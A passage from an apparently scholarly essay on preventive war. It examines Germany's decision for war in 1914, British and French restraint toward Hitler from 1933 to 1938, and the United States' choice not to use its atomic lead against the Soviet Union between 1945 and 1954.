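Fischer concluded that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. He thought instability at home and the belief that time was against them drove its leaders. He based part of his case on Moltke's memorandum, arguing that a man who feared 1917 so much must have wanted to fight before then. The memorandum's editor, a retired colonel, had thought the opposite, because it asks only for rearmament. It calls for universal conscription from October 1914, or October 1915 at the latest, and many of those recruits would have been no use in a war that began in the summer of 1914. The colonel has a point about this document, but Moltke's conversation with Conrad supports Fischer much more strongly.

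The historian Marc Trachtenberg challenged Fischer's use of evidence in *New Light on 1914*, a forum by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017). He does not deny that the war was preventive for Germany, but he argues that Russian and French leaders thought in similar terms, so a preventive motive does not show that Germany was mainly responsible. He also draws on Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), which stresses Serbia's part in the crisis and presents Austria-Hungary's complaints against Serbia as well founded. On this view, Russia and France challenged a vital interest of Austria-Hungary, and therefore of Germany, by protecting Serbia.

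Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker replied to him in the same forum. Copeland holds that Germany preferred a continental war to one confined to Serbia, because this might be its last good chance to fight Russia. He thinks France and Russia wanted to keep the peace and mobilised only because they expected war within days, which would make their motive preemptive. Schuker adds that in those two countries preventive thinking was largely limited to soldiers, who had little power.

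Schuker nevertheless objects to calling Germany's war preventive, because its leaders had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would turn hostile. But a motive can be preventive even if the fear behind it is exaggerated, as Van Evera's false windows show. Robert Jervis, who introduced the forum, did not find Germany's fears unreasonable.

A mixed account, between Fischer's and his critics', holds that German leaders took a gamble. Levy, writing on the Cambridge Blog, treats the growth of Russian military power as the most fundamental structural change in the decade before the war, though only one of its many causes. Jarausch argues that Bethmann saw three possible results of backing Austria-Hungary. Bethmann thought a local war against Serbia would be a diplomatic triumph and might split Russia from France. He would accept a continental war against Russia and France, because the generals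 expected to win it, but not a world war that included Britain. Frank Zagare, in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, puts more weight on Germany and Austria-Hungary's mistaken belief that Russia would stand aside in the end.

### Testing the accounts against July

On 5 and 6 July the Kaiser and Bethmann promised to support Austria-Hungary whatever it decided to do about Serbia. A general at the meeting wrote in his diary that those present expected Russia not to intervene. That supports Zagare, but Bethmann's remark about a world war shows that he, at least, knew they might be wrong.

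For the next two weeks, German officials complained mainly that Austria was moving too slowly. Bethmann wanted Austria-Hungary to defeat Serbia quickly, before Russia and France had time to react, and then make friendly gestures to them. On 20 July he asked the Kaiser to stop the crown prince from sending warlike telegrams, because even a small incident might turn the local conflict into a larger one. He would have had little reason to take such care if he had preferred a continental war, so his conduct in these weeks fits a gamble that the war would stay local better than a plan for a wider one.

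The evidence from the last week of July is less favorable to Bethmann. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, and Germany turned down a British proposal for a conference. On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's conciliatory reply and decided there was no longer a reason for war. He suggested that the Austrians occupy Belgrade and stop there. Bethmann passed this idea to Vienna late and in a weakened form, and Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day. Bethmann did not press Vienna hard to negotiate until the night of 29 to 30 July, after Britain had warned that it would not stay out of a war involving France.

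Copeland thinks these late appeals were meant to make Russia look guilty. They also fit Jarausch's account, in which Britain's entry was the one result Bethmann could not accept. On either reading, Bethmann had been prepared to fight France and Russia.

Trachtenberg explains the delay differently. In a crisis, the danger of war makes states compromise, so a government may hold out until the last moment without having decided to fight. He also notes that neither Russia nor France seriously considered terms that would have punished Serbia without ending its independence. He is right that stubbornness doesn't prove a plan, but this doesn't explain why Bethmann took such a risk over Serbia in 1914 after counselling restraint in the Balkan wars. Bethmann's talks with Riezler show that he took it because he thought Russia was growing too strong and that Austria-Hungary, his last important ally,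 might desert him if he refused to support it.

Trachtenberg's argument is stronger for the final days. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, before Germany did. Moltke had already sent Bethmann a memorandum on 29 July, translated as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), in which he took for granted that the war would spread and pressed for mobilisation. Once the Russians had begun to assemble, each day Germany waited left it less time to defeat France, which gave German leaders an urgent reason to attack as well as their long-term one.

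The preventive motive therefore explains Germany's willingness to risk a continental war in July better than it explains the exact path to the fighting. For Moltke, the motive may have been enough by itself. Lambi, in *Epilogue*, a chapter on German naval policy, likewise concludes that the army saw the crisis as its opportunity for the preventive war it had urged since 1912. Bethmann needed more, as his refusal in June shows.

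### The wars Germany did not start

Germany had passed up better chances to attack, under Bismarck in 1875 and 1887 and again in 1905, when the odds were probably most favourable. Japan had destroyed much of the Russian navy and beaten the Russian army in Manchuria, and a revolution was spreading through Russian cities. France could expect almost no help from its Russian ally, and its understanding with Britain was only a year old.

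In 1905 Germany was in a bitter dispute with France over Morocco, which gave it a pretext for war. The Kaiser demanded an international conference instead of attacking. In July he met the tsar at Björkö, off the Finnish coast, and persuaded him to sign a defensive treaty, which Russian ministers later refused to carry out. Germany accepted the result when the conference went against it in 1906.

Good odds were not enough to make Germany start a preventive war then. Russia was so weak that German leaders had no date in mind by which they expected to be too weak to win, and they still hoped to break up the opposing alliance through diplomacy. This supports Lebow's view that leaders act more readily to escape a worsening position than to use a good opportunity.

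German and Austrian military leaders later regretted missing another chance for war. When Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, Russia objected but was still too weak to fight, and it gave way in 1909. Early in 1914, according to Fischer, Moltke told Conrad that it was useless to hanker after that missed opportunity. So Moltke believed the odds had been better five years earlier, yet Germany had kept the peace then.

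These comparisons across four decades are rough, because Germany's rulers and alliances changed along with the balance of power. Bethmann's change of mind between 4 June and 6 July 1914 is a closer comparison. The new staff studies confirmed a fear of Russia he already held, so they can't explain much of the change. The assassination mattered more, because it gave Austria-Hungary a quarrel of its own and Germany could therefore count on it to fight. Bethmann doubted Austria-Hungary would fight for purely German interests, but he thought Germany had a chance of winning a war that began with an Austrian quarrel.

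The crisis also offered a possible gain without a continental war, if France held Russia back and their alliance broke up as a result. The assassination at Sarajevo had also removed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, who had stood in the way of war. In March, the German ambassador in Vienna had told Conrad that two people were preventing a war, the Archduke and the Kaiser. The ambassador expected neither to choose war unless events left them no alternative.

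### Bismarck's objection and what had changed

Levy quotes Bismarck comparing preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Attacking meant accepting the certain losses of a war to avoid a later one that might never happen, and Bismarck did not think a statesman could see far enough ahead to justify that.

Bismarck's other objection, that victory would leave Germany with more enemies, was much weaker by 1914. His successors had let his treaty with Russia lapse in 1890, and Russia had turned to France, so a German attack could no longer drive the two together. Britain had since settled its colonial disputes with both. It was still uncommitted, though, and Germany's invasion of Belgium helped bring it into the war.

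Germany also had fewer peaceful ways to slow its decline. Moltke said in 1912 that Germany could not afford to arm as fast as its opponents. Austria-Hungary, its one dependable great-power ally, was weakening. Bethmann had spent years seeking an understanding with Britain, and he told Haussmann in 1918 that nothing else could have prevented the war. In the summer of 1914 he was dismayed by reports of naval talks between Britain and Russia, which the British Admiralty denied.

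The balance between soldiers and civilians had also changed. Bismarck had overruled the elder Moltke twice. Riezler admired Bethmann's mind but thought he had "absolutely no talent for dealing with the military". Bethmann could resist the generals' arguments in peacetime, but in a crisis he depended on their promise that Germany had a good chance in a continental war and on their only plan for fighting it.

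In principle, Bethmann still agreed with Bismarck. When he offered to resign in March 1912, he told the Kaiser that starting a war would be a sin if neither Germany's honour nor its vital interests were in danger, even if victory seemed certain. That allowed war in defence of vital interests, and by July 1914 he had decided that Austria-Hungary's survival as a great power was one of them. His warning about thrones proved correct. By the end of 1918 the German, Austro-Hungarian and Russian monarchies had all fallen.

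### Everyone's favoured year

*Better Now Than Later* (Snyder, 2014) found that all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment to fight. They could not all have been right, since a shift in power that hurts one side helps the other. If Germany was right to expect worse odds in 1917, Russia and France should have expected better ones and done all they could to postpone a war. Snyder takes this shared view as a sign of the limits of bargaining theory and of rationalist explanations in general.

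The two sides were worried about different things. Snyder explains in Good Authority that France and Russia were unusually well prepared in 1914 and had promised each other unconditional support. Each feared that in the next crisis it might have to face Germany alone. If they let Serbia fall, Germany and Austria-Hungary could also win new allies in the Balkans and gain control of the Turkish Straits, on which Russian trade depended. Copeland's objection applies here too. He distinguishes preferring war now to war later from preferring war to peace, and he thinks only Germany preferred war to peace.

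German leaders assumed that the alliance between France and Russia would hold and grow stronger, while French and Russian leaders feared that it would not. If Bethmann had known how anxious they were, he would have had a good reason to wait. Neither ally could safely have told him, so a bargaining theorist might treat this as a case of private information. Snyder puts more of the blame on faith in the offensive, nationalist politics at home, and weak civilian control of war plans, all of which made leaders expect the worst if they waited.

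Some German diplomats also expected Russia to back down in 1914 because it would be stronger if it waited. They considered the army divisions Russia would gain but not its fear of losing its ally, Serbia and the Straits, so the gamble looked safer than it was.

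## Britain and France, 1933 to 1938: waiting while Germany rearmed

In 1914 Germany's leaders chose war because they feared a decline that they may have exaggerated. From 1933 to 1938 Britain and France watched Germany rearm and did not attack, and the war they eventually fought killed tens of millions of people. Advocates of preventive war have cited this case ever since. But to be fair, we have to judge the decision by what the two governments believed about the balance of power at the time, even though those beliefs were often wrong.

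### How the balance moved

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks and aircraft. It also barred German troops from the Rhineland, the region next to France and Belgium, which left western Germany open to a French advance. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Germany had begun to rearm in secret, but its army was still smaller than even Poland's, which had more than 250,000 men.

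Four days after taking office, Hitler told his generals that the military build-up would be the riskiest period, according to notes taken by one of them, Curt Liebmann. He said this period would show whether France had statesmen, because if it did, France would attack rather than give Germany time.

The Correlates of War project, an academic database on states and wars, gives these figures for military spending, in billions of dollars of the time:

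| Year | Germany | Britain | France | Britain and France together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 1936 | 2.33 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| 1938 | 7.42 | 1.86 | 0.92 | 2.78 |

Germany went from spending about half as much as Britain and France combined to more than twice as much. The comparison is rough because it depends on exchange rates. France devalued the franc in 1936, so its flat dollar figures hide a real increase. Annual spending also leaves out the forces a country already has. Germany was outspending both rivals together by 1936, but it had started from almost nothing. *La politique française de réarmement de 1936 à 1940* (2005) rejects the common claim that a lack of modern weapons explains the French defeat of 1940.

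### The Polish proposal of 1933

According to many accounts, Marshal Józef Piłsudski, who dominated Polish politics, invited France to join a preventive war against Germany in the spring of 1933. No archival record of the talks has been found. Gmurczyk-Wrońska, in *Józef Piłsudski and the Polish-French Alliance (1926–1935)*, reports that most historians think he did raise the idea with France through envoys, but only to test its reaction. She suspects that he expected a refusal and wanted to cover himself before seeking terms with Germany.

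Other accounts disagree about whether Poland meant to fight. *The Polish Blitz, More than a Mere Footnote to History* (2009) argues that Poland's leaders prepared for war in earnest and that Western appeasement doomed the plan. *How the Polish Leader Blackmailed the German Fuhrer* (2026), a Russian article, treats the threat as a way to extract a deal from Hitler. Piłsudski reinforced the Polish garrison at Westerplatte, beside the disputed port of Danzig, in March 1933, but Poland withdrew the extra soldiers after a complaint to the League of Nations. In January 1934, Poland signed a declaration of non-violence with Germany. These actions fit a probe or a threat better than a settled plan for war.

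The French position is clearer. Later in 1933 Piłsudski sent another emissary to ask what France would do if Germany attacked Poland, and learned that it would send personnel and supplies but would not fight. If France would not fight to defend Poland, it was very unlikely to join Poland in attacking Germany.

France and Britain had agreed in December 1932 that Germany should have equal rights in armaments, and in 1933 they were still negotiating over disarmament. Neither was planning to attack. In October 1933 Neville Chamberlain, then Britain's finance minister, called for "some strengthening of our defences". An attack that year would have been easiest militarily but hardest to justify, because Hitler had only just taken power and Germany had no army that could threaten France.

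### The Rhineland, March 1936

On 7 March 1936 nineteen German infantry battalions, roughly 20,000 men, marched into the Rhineland, and three of them crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. The move itself shifted power toward Germany. Parker notes in *The First Capitulation* that it moved the area from which Germany could attack in the west, and the line its army could defend, forward by about a hundred miles. France could no longer expect to march into undefended territory if Hitler attacked one of France's eastern allies.

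With full mobilisation, France could raise about a hundred divisions, but its standing army had only about 340,000 men on paper, not many more than Germany's, and no substantial force ready to advance at short notice. General Maurice Gamelin, the chief of staff, told ministers that challenging the Germans would require full mobilisation, at a cost of 30 million francs a day, and could lead to full-scale war. French intelligence made the task look harder by counting police and Nazi paramilitaries as soldiers, which put German strength in the Rhineland at nearly 300,000.

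The ministers who had to decide belonged to a caretaker government, with an election close and money leaving the country fast. Only one of them, Georges Mandel, pressed for immediate military action. The foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, went to London for support. The British gave him a vague statement about French security and agreed to staff talks, which they ended after five days.

British leaders did not want to fight over the Rhineland. Their chiefs of staff said they could send France at most two divisions, with obsolete equipment, after three weeks' preparation. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, had already suggested that the French negotiate away their rights in the zone. The Foreign Office complained in a memorandum that Britain had hoped to trade this concession, and Hitler had taken it without giving anything in return. Much of the British public thought Germany was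 entitled to station soldiers on its own soil.

After the war the German general Heinz Guderian told French officers that if they had intervened when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936, "Hitler would have fallen". *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936* (Lemay, 2006) disputes two claims behind this belief: that Hitler's generals opposed the operation, and that the army had orders to leave if France reacted. It finds that the generals had wanted the operation since late 1933 and that the army never had such orders. Werner von Blomberg, the war minister, panicked when French troops gathered at the border and begged Hitler to withdraw. A quick French advance might therefore have succeeded, but France could not count on winning without a fight, and the officers had little reason to overthrow Hitler for doing what they wanted.

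Levy summarises an argument by Scott Silverstone that British leaders also feared a preventive war would leave an unstable settlement that few people regarded as legitimate. France had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923 to enforce reparations. It left in 1925, having angered Britain without weakening Germany for long. Silverstone's later book, *From Hitler's Germany to Saddam's Iraq*, disputes the belief that an early attack would have prevented the Second World War. His argument explains British reluctance well but is less convincing as a defence of doing nothing, because even a temporary return to the demilitarised zone would have kept Germany's western border exposed.

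Watt (1956), in *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, warns that the crisis looks like a turning point mainly in hindsight. This is true of Hitler's ambitions, which people could still dispute in 1936. But the zone's military importance was already known. Within a month of the reoccupation, Winston Churchill predicted that German forts there would free troops to attack through Belgium and Holland.

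### What Britain believed about German air power

Britain worried most about German bombers, while France worried most about the German army. In March 1935 Hitler falsely told the British foreign secretary that Germany had already reached parity with Britain in the air. Hitler had a reason to exaggerate Germany's strength, although governments usually worry that a rising state will hide it. Germany was in most danger of attack while it was weak, so it was safer if its rivals thought it no longer was.

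British officials could not easily check such claims. *The German Air Force* (1939), an article in a British engineering journal, noted that Germany treated sending information about its air force abroad as treason. It also said that wild misstatements were common and that claims of German superiority had influenced opinion at the time of Munich. According to HistoryNet's review of his book, the historian Joseph Maiolo likewise finds that bad intelligence led Germany's opponents to overestimate its forces.

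The largest error was overestimating what German bombers could do. In 1937 British planners assumed that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people, but German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. In August 1938 the German air force had about 2,900 aircraft, little more than half of them ready for use. It had asked General Hellmuth Felmy to study an air war against Britain, and he reported that September that he did not have the means to win one.

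The French made similar mistakes. Their air force chief, Joseph Vuillemin, toured German airfields in August 1938, where his hosts put on a show of strength. He came home warning that in a war Germany would destroy his force within two weeks.

### Buying time

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. By the time of the Rhineland crisis, they believed the balance of power had already shifted towards Germany, but they expected British rearmament to reverse that shift by the end of the decade, and they used appeasement to delay the fight until then.

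If this is right, Britain saw no closing window in 1936 because it thought it was behind Germany and catching up. It therefore had Ostrel's reason to wait rather than Tarvia's reason to attack. People who ask why Britain did not use its superiority assume that its ministers knew they had it. When historians count a state as ahead and find that it did not attack, they need to check whether its leaders also thought it was ahead.

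In November 1937 Hitler told his military chiefs, according to notes by his adjutant Friedrich Hossbach, that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest because other countries' rearmament would erode its lead. This supports the British forecast that Germany's lead would shrink, but it also shows a weakness in Britain's strategy of waiting. Germany could see Britain arming, and so had a reason to fight before Britain was ready.

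Ripsman and Levy argue that French leaders were more pessimistic about the trend than British leaders and more open to acting early, but would not fight Germany without Britain. Flandin's trip to London fits this account, as does a meeting in April 1938 at which the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, told the British that Hitler's aims went further than Napoleon's. Daladier gave way at Munich five months later even though he understood Hitler's aims.

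The older view is that the leaders of both countries were naive or lacked nerve. A group of British journalists made this charge in *Guilty Men* (1940), and Churchill's memoirs gave it lasting influence. The best evidence for it concerns Chamberlain, who became prime minister in 1937. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man whose word could be relied on. A month after Munich, he told his cabinet that there had been "false emphasis" on rearmament. His government also put off building a large army to fight on the continent until early 1939, which is hard to explain if it thought it was preparing for an unavoidable war.

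Both explanations can be partly right. Chamberlain may have hoped that stronger air defences and bombers would deter Germany, so that rearmament and concessions together would prevent war. His military advisers were more inclined to plan for a war they expected. The wish to buy time explains why Britain armed and why it wanted to avoid a fight in 1936. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler helps explain why he thought the disadvantages of delay were acceptable in 1938.

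### Munich, September 1938

In 1938 Hitler threatened to invade Czechoslovakia, France's ally, unless it gave up the Sudetenland, a border region with a large German-speaking population and most of the Czech fortifications. Britain and France had to decide whether to fight now or later, although fighting for Czechoslovakia would not strictly have been a preventive war, since a German attack was only days away.

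On 20 September 1938 General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the committee that coordinated British defence, sent the cabinet a secret note, which The National Archives has published. He advised that "time is in our favour" and that it would be better to fight in six to twelve months. His main reason was that Britain could greatly improve its defences against air attack and so deprive Germany of its only chance of a quick victory. Chamberlain had flown to see Hitler five days earlier, so the note supported a policy he had already begun. On 30 September, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland.

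Ismay was right that waiting would improve Britain's air defences. In September 1938 Britain had 29 fighter squadrons ready, and only five flew modern Hurricanes. Its radar stations covered little more than the Thames estuary. A year later, most squadrons had modern fighters, and the system that won the Battle of Britain in 1940 was largely in place. Britain also entered the war more united, with the support of Canada and South Africa, which had made clear in 1936 that they would not fight over the Rhineland.

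On land the delay helped Germany. Churchill argued that Britain and France were better prepared in 1938, and that the Czechs were far more formidable than the Poles, whom Germany defeated in 1939. The historian Williamson Murray used German and British archives and reached a similar conclusion about the military balance after Munich. Czechoslovakia could mobilise about 35 divisions. Alfred Jodl, a senior German planner, testified at Nuremberg that Germany would have had only five regular and seven reserve divisions to hold its unfinished western defences against France. When Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, it captured 469 tanks and more than 1,500 aircraft. Three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France and the Low Countries in 1940 used Czech tanks.

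The year of delay improved Britain's chance of surviving alone but reduced France's chance of surviving. British leaders focused too much on the danger they feared most and undervalued the Czech army they were giving up. They could have seen this at the time, because they knew roughly how many divisions the Czechs had.

### Whether they should have fought

The case for fighting was strongest in 1938, on the evidence available at the time. Hitler had annexed Austria in March and was openly threatening Czechoslovakia, which had a large army and was willing to fight beside France. Success was still uncertain. Gamelin, the French commander, had no plan for a rapid offensive into Germany, and when war came in 1939 the French army barely moved while Germany conquered Poland. It might have done equally little to help Czechoslovakia in 1938.

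The choice in 1936 was more evenly balanced. A French advance would probably have begun a small war on favourable terms, but ministers expected a large one, and Britain would not help. Their decision not to advance was reasonable if we accept Gamelin's estimates. They should have questioned those estimates harder, because an army that could not dislodge about 20,000 men without mobilising the nation was a problem whatever Hitler did next.

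Restraint can still lead to far more deaths than an early war, even when leaders have sensible reasons for it. Suppose that a fight over the Rhineland had killed 800,000 people, one-fiftieth of the roughly 40 million who died in the later war in Europe. The fight would still have saved lives on average if it had reduced the chance of the later war by more than two percentage points. British ministers doubted that it would, with some reason, since a beaten Germany might have rearmed again with a stronger grievance. But they had much less reason to assume that waiting was safe.

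## The United States, 1945 to 1954: an atomic lead not used to attack the Soviet Union

After 1945 American leaders were sure of their lead in atomic weapons, whereas British ministers in the 1930s had doubted that they were ahead of Germany. Only the United States had the bomb, and for four years no Soviet weapon could do comparable harm to an American city. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb eventually, and several prominent people urged the United States to use its advantage before it disappeared. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both decided not to, and many of their advisers' secret papers on the question are now public.

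### How large the lead was

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. It was the only country with atomic weapons until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and it kept a large lead in them for years afterwards.

| End of year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
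| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

The American figures come from the government's declassified count, and the Soviet ones are estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

For most of the monopoly, the United States also had few aircraft that could deliver its bombs. Only 27 of its B-29 bombers could carry one in 1946, about 30 in mid-1948 and about 60 by the end of that year. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman that no bomb was assembled and ready for use. When Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, practised an attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, no crew completed the mission as planned. By June 1950 more than 260 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and by the end of 1954 Strategic Air Command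 had about a thousand bombers, most of them jets.

Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American science during the war, guessed in 1944 that a rival could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought it might take twenty. On 1 July 1949, eight weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one.

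After this surprise, some officials feared that they had underestimated Soviet strength. The Air Force secretary, Stuart Symington, wrote that Soviet technical capacity was greater than even the most pessimistic experts had believed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 1,200 copies of the B-29 by July 1952. Kenney (1950), the general in charge of the Air University, complained in a letter to the Air Force chief of staff that this estimate was too low and that the number could easily be 1,500. The Soviet Union built fewer than 900 copies in all.

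These errors affected when the question of war seemed urgent. Until September 1949, when American aircraft detected fallout from the Soviet test, most officials thought the monopoly would last several more years, so they never had to decide whether to let it end.

### Who argued for war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, wanted to use the monopoly to create an international authority that would control atomic energy. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. He expected the threat to succeed, but he was willing to fight if it failed. In a private letter of May 1948 he predicted that Soviet armies would overrun Western Europe and do damage that no reconquest could undo, and he still thought the war would be worth fighting. Russell later denied having held such views, then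 admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had.

Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, also favoured an ultimatum. In April 1948 he told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had helped design the bomb, apparently wanted to attack the Soviet Union without an ultimatum. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying that if people proposed to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask "why not today?" His case for war is known mainly from remarks that other people recalled, so it is hard to tell how fully he had worked it out.

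Some military officers made similar arguments inside the government. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces them through war plans, lectures and reports. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini concluded that "offensive measures" would be the only generally effective defence, and that the United States should revise what it counts as aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the board's report to the White House and marked the paragraphs containing these conclusions as a political matter for the president.

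Gentile treats this as support for preventive war, but much of it concerned an enemy already preparing to attack, which is closer to preemption. General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, had made a less ambiguous case in an official study of the air war against Japan, arguing that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force meant for America's eventual destruction.

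The argument became public in 1950, two months into the Korean War. In a speech in Boston on 25 August, the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, asked Americans to become "aggressors for peace". He said they should be willing to do anything for peace, including "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Days later Anderson told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

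The State Department disowned Matthews's speech at once, but he kept his post until the following summer, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, relieved Anderson of his command, and Anderson retired within months. He had embarrassed the government in public, and people who held similar views more discreetly did not suffer for it. Eisenhower, for example, appointed von Neumann to the Atomic Energy Commission.

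Matthews also had supporters. Pace's *What Are We Waiting For* describes letters from Americans who saw the bomb as a certain way to win and couldn't understand why the government hesitated. One man sent Matthews the lyrics of a marching song. Many of these people did not know how few bombs the country had or how hard they were to deliver.

### What an atomic attack could achieve

In October 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs how much atomic bombing would damage the Soviet war effort. A committee of six officers from the three services answered the following May in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). The report examined the war plan at the time, which called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 cities in about thirty days. That was more than twice as many bombs as the United States had at the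 end of 1948.

The committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it expected the industrial loss to be temporary. It also expected the Soviet government to keep fighting and to keep control of its people, most of whom would be angrier and more willing to fight. The bombing would not seriously hinder the Soviet army's first advance into Western Europe and the Middle East, although a shortage of fuel would slow the army later.

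The estimates of morale were educated guesses, and the Joint Chiefs said such reactions could not be firmly evaluated, but recent history made the estimates plausible. The Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite losing about 27 million people, ten times the committee's figure. The historian David Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs' next emergency war plan assumed that an atomic attack on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

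Harmon and colleagues thought the bomb was the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to Soviet war industry, and they recommended using it early in any war. But the plan they studied assumed the Soviet Union had started the war. The United States would then have to fight anyway, and the bombing would help. To justify starting a war, the bombing would have had to win it, or at least stop the Soviet Union from recovering.

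### The rejection in NSC 68

In April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze of the State Department completed the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy after the Soviet atomic test. *NSC 68* warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a heavy surprise atomic attack. The group considered continuing the current policy, withdrawing from world affairs, going to war soon and building up American strength.

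Supporters of war with the Soviet Union believed that it was already at war with the West in every way but open fighting, and that democracies might mobilise fully only once a war had begun. Nitze's group called this "a powerful argument in the light of history".

*NSC 68* rejected preventive war partly for the military reasons that Harmon's committee had given. An atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender, and the Soviet army could still dominate most or all of Europe and Asia. *NSC 68* also included the Joint Chiefs' assessment that Soviet forces could overrun nearly all of Western Europe in 1950. The United States would then face a long war that would ruin the countries it wanted to protect.

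The drafters also objected on moral and political grounds. They thought that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". They expected even more people in Western Europe to doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable international order afterwards. Because these papers were secret, the drafters had little reason to profess principles they didn't hold. They ruled out an attack unless a Soviet attack was under way or imminent, which still allowed preemption.

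NSC 68 recommended that the United States rearm. Unlike Germany before 1914, the United States could afford to outspend its rival. Its output in 1949 was $255 billion, against about $65 billion for the Soviet Union, and it was spending only 6 per cent of its output on its armed forces. That share more than doubled after the Korean War began.

The case is a poor test of Copeland's theory, because the United States was still far ahead in the resources behind military power. It was losing its monopoly on atomic weapons but had good prospects of staying the stronger country.

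### Eisenhower's deliberations

The debate over preventive war continued after the United States rearmed. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, seven months after Eisenhower took office, and its bomber force was growing. Eisenhower had already arranged a secret six-week review of strategy, Project Solarium, in the White House's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953). The project's planners considered studying an ultimatum that would give the Soviet Union two years to reach a settlement or face general war, but they dropped the idea.

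In his letter that September to John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, Eisenhower worried that a permanent arms race might force the country into war or some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war "at the most propitious moment". He was raising a question rather than proposing a plan, but because he raised it privately with the official closest to him on foreign policy, the letter is much better evidence of his thinking than anything he said at a press conference.

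In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs briefed President Eisenhower on whether to deliberately provoke a war with the Soviet Union before its thermonuclear weapons became a serious danger. The Army chief of staff, General Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would be contrary to the principles on which the United States was founded. Eisenhower worried mainly about what would follow a victory. In June he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, with starving people and no government or communications. In August he told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

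The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* (1954), a draft for discussion on 21 December, called for the United States and its allies to "reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". According to the draft, only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, and military action was unacceptable both to the United States and to its main allies. The council adopted a revised policy in January 1955.

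Some of them also wanted to tell Moscow clearly that the United States did not intend to provoke war. If Soviet leaders expected an American attack, they might start a war themselves at a time of their choosing.

Eisenhower still wanted the option of using atomic weapons first once a crisis had begun. A White House memorandum (1954), written two weeks before the council's meeting, records that he insisted on keeping that freedom if American troops were to stay in Europe. A later National Security Council report again rejected preventive war, this time also against China, whose nuclear programme American officials would consider attacking in the 1960s.

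### Trachtenberg's argument

Bernard Brodie recalled in 1959 that preventive war had been a live issue before 1950 for "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. Marc Trachtenberg disputed this sort of account in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89). He found that concern about the shifting nuclear balance ran through American strategy from 1949 to 1954, and that senior officials discussed preventive war far more seriously than later generations assumed.

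He also used the balance to explain how much risk the United States was willing to take. When China entered the Korean War in late 1950, American leaders avoided escalating because they felt weak and expected rearmament to improve their position. By 1952 and 1953 they felt stronger and were more willing to widen the war. On this reading, officials followed shifts in the balance closely, even though they never used a period of advantage to attack the Soviet Union.

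Trachtenberg had not expected to find this. In a later collection of essays, discussed in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), he acknowledged that he had been wrong about how common preventive motives were. Richard Betts, one of the reviewers, welcomed this evidence but thought Trachtenberg gave too little weight to the difference between preventive and preemptive war and was a little too sympathetic to preventive logic.

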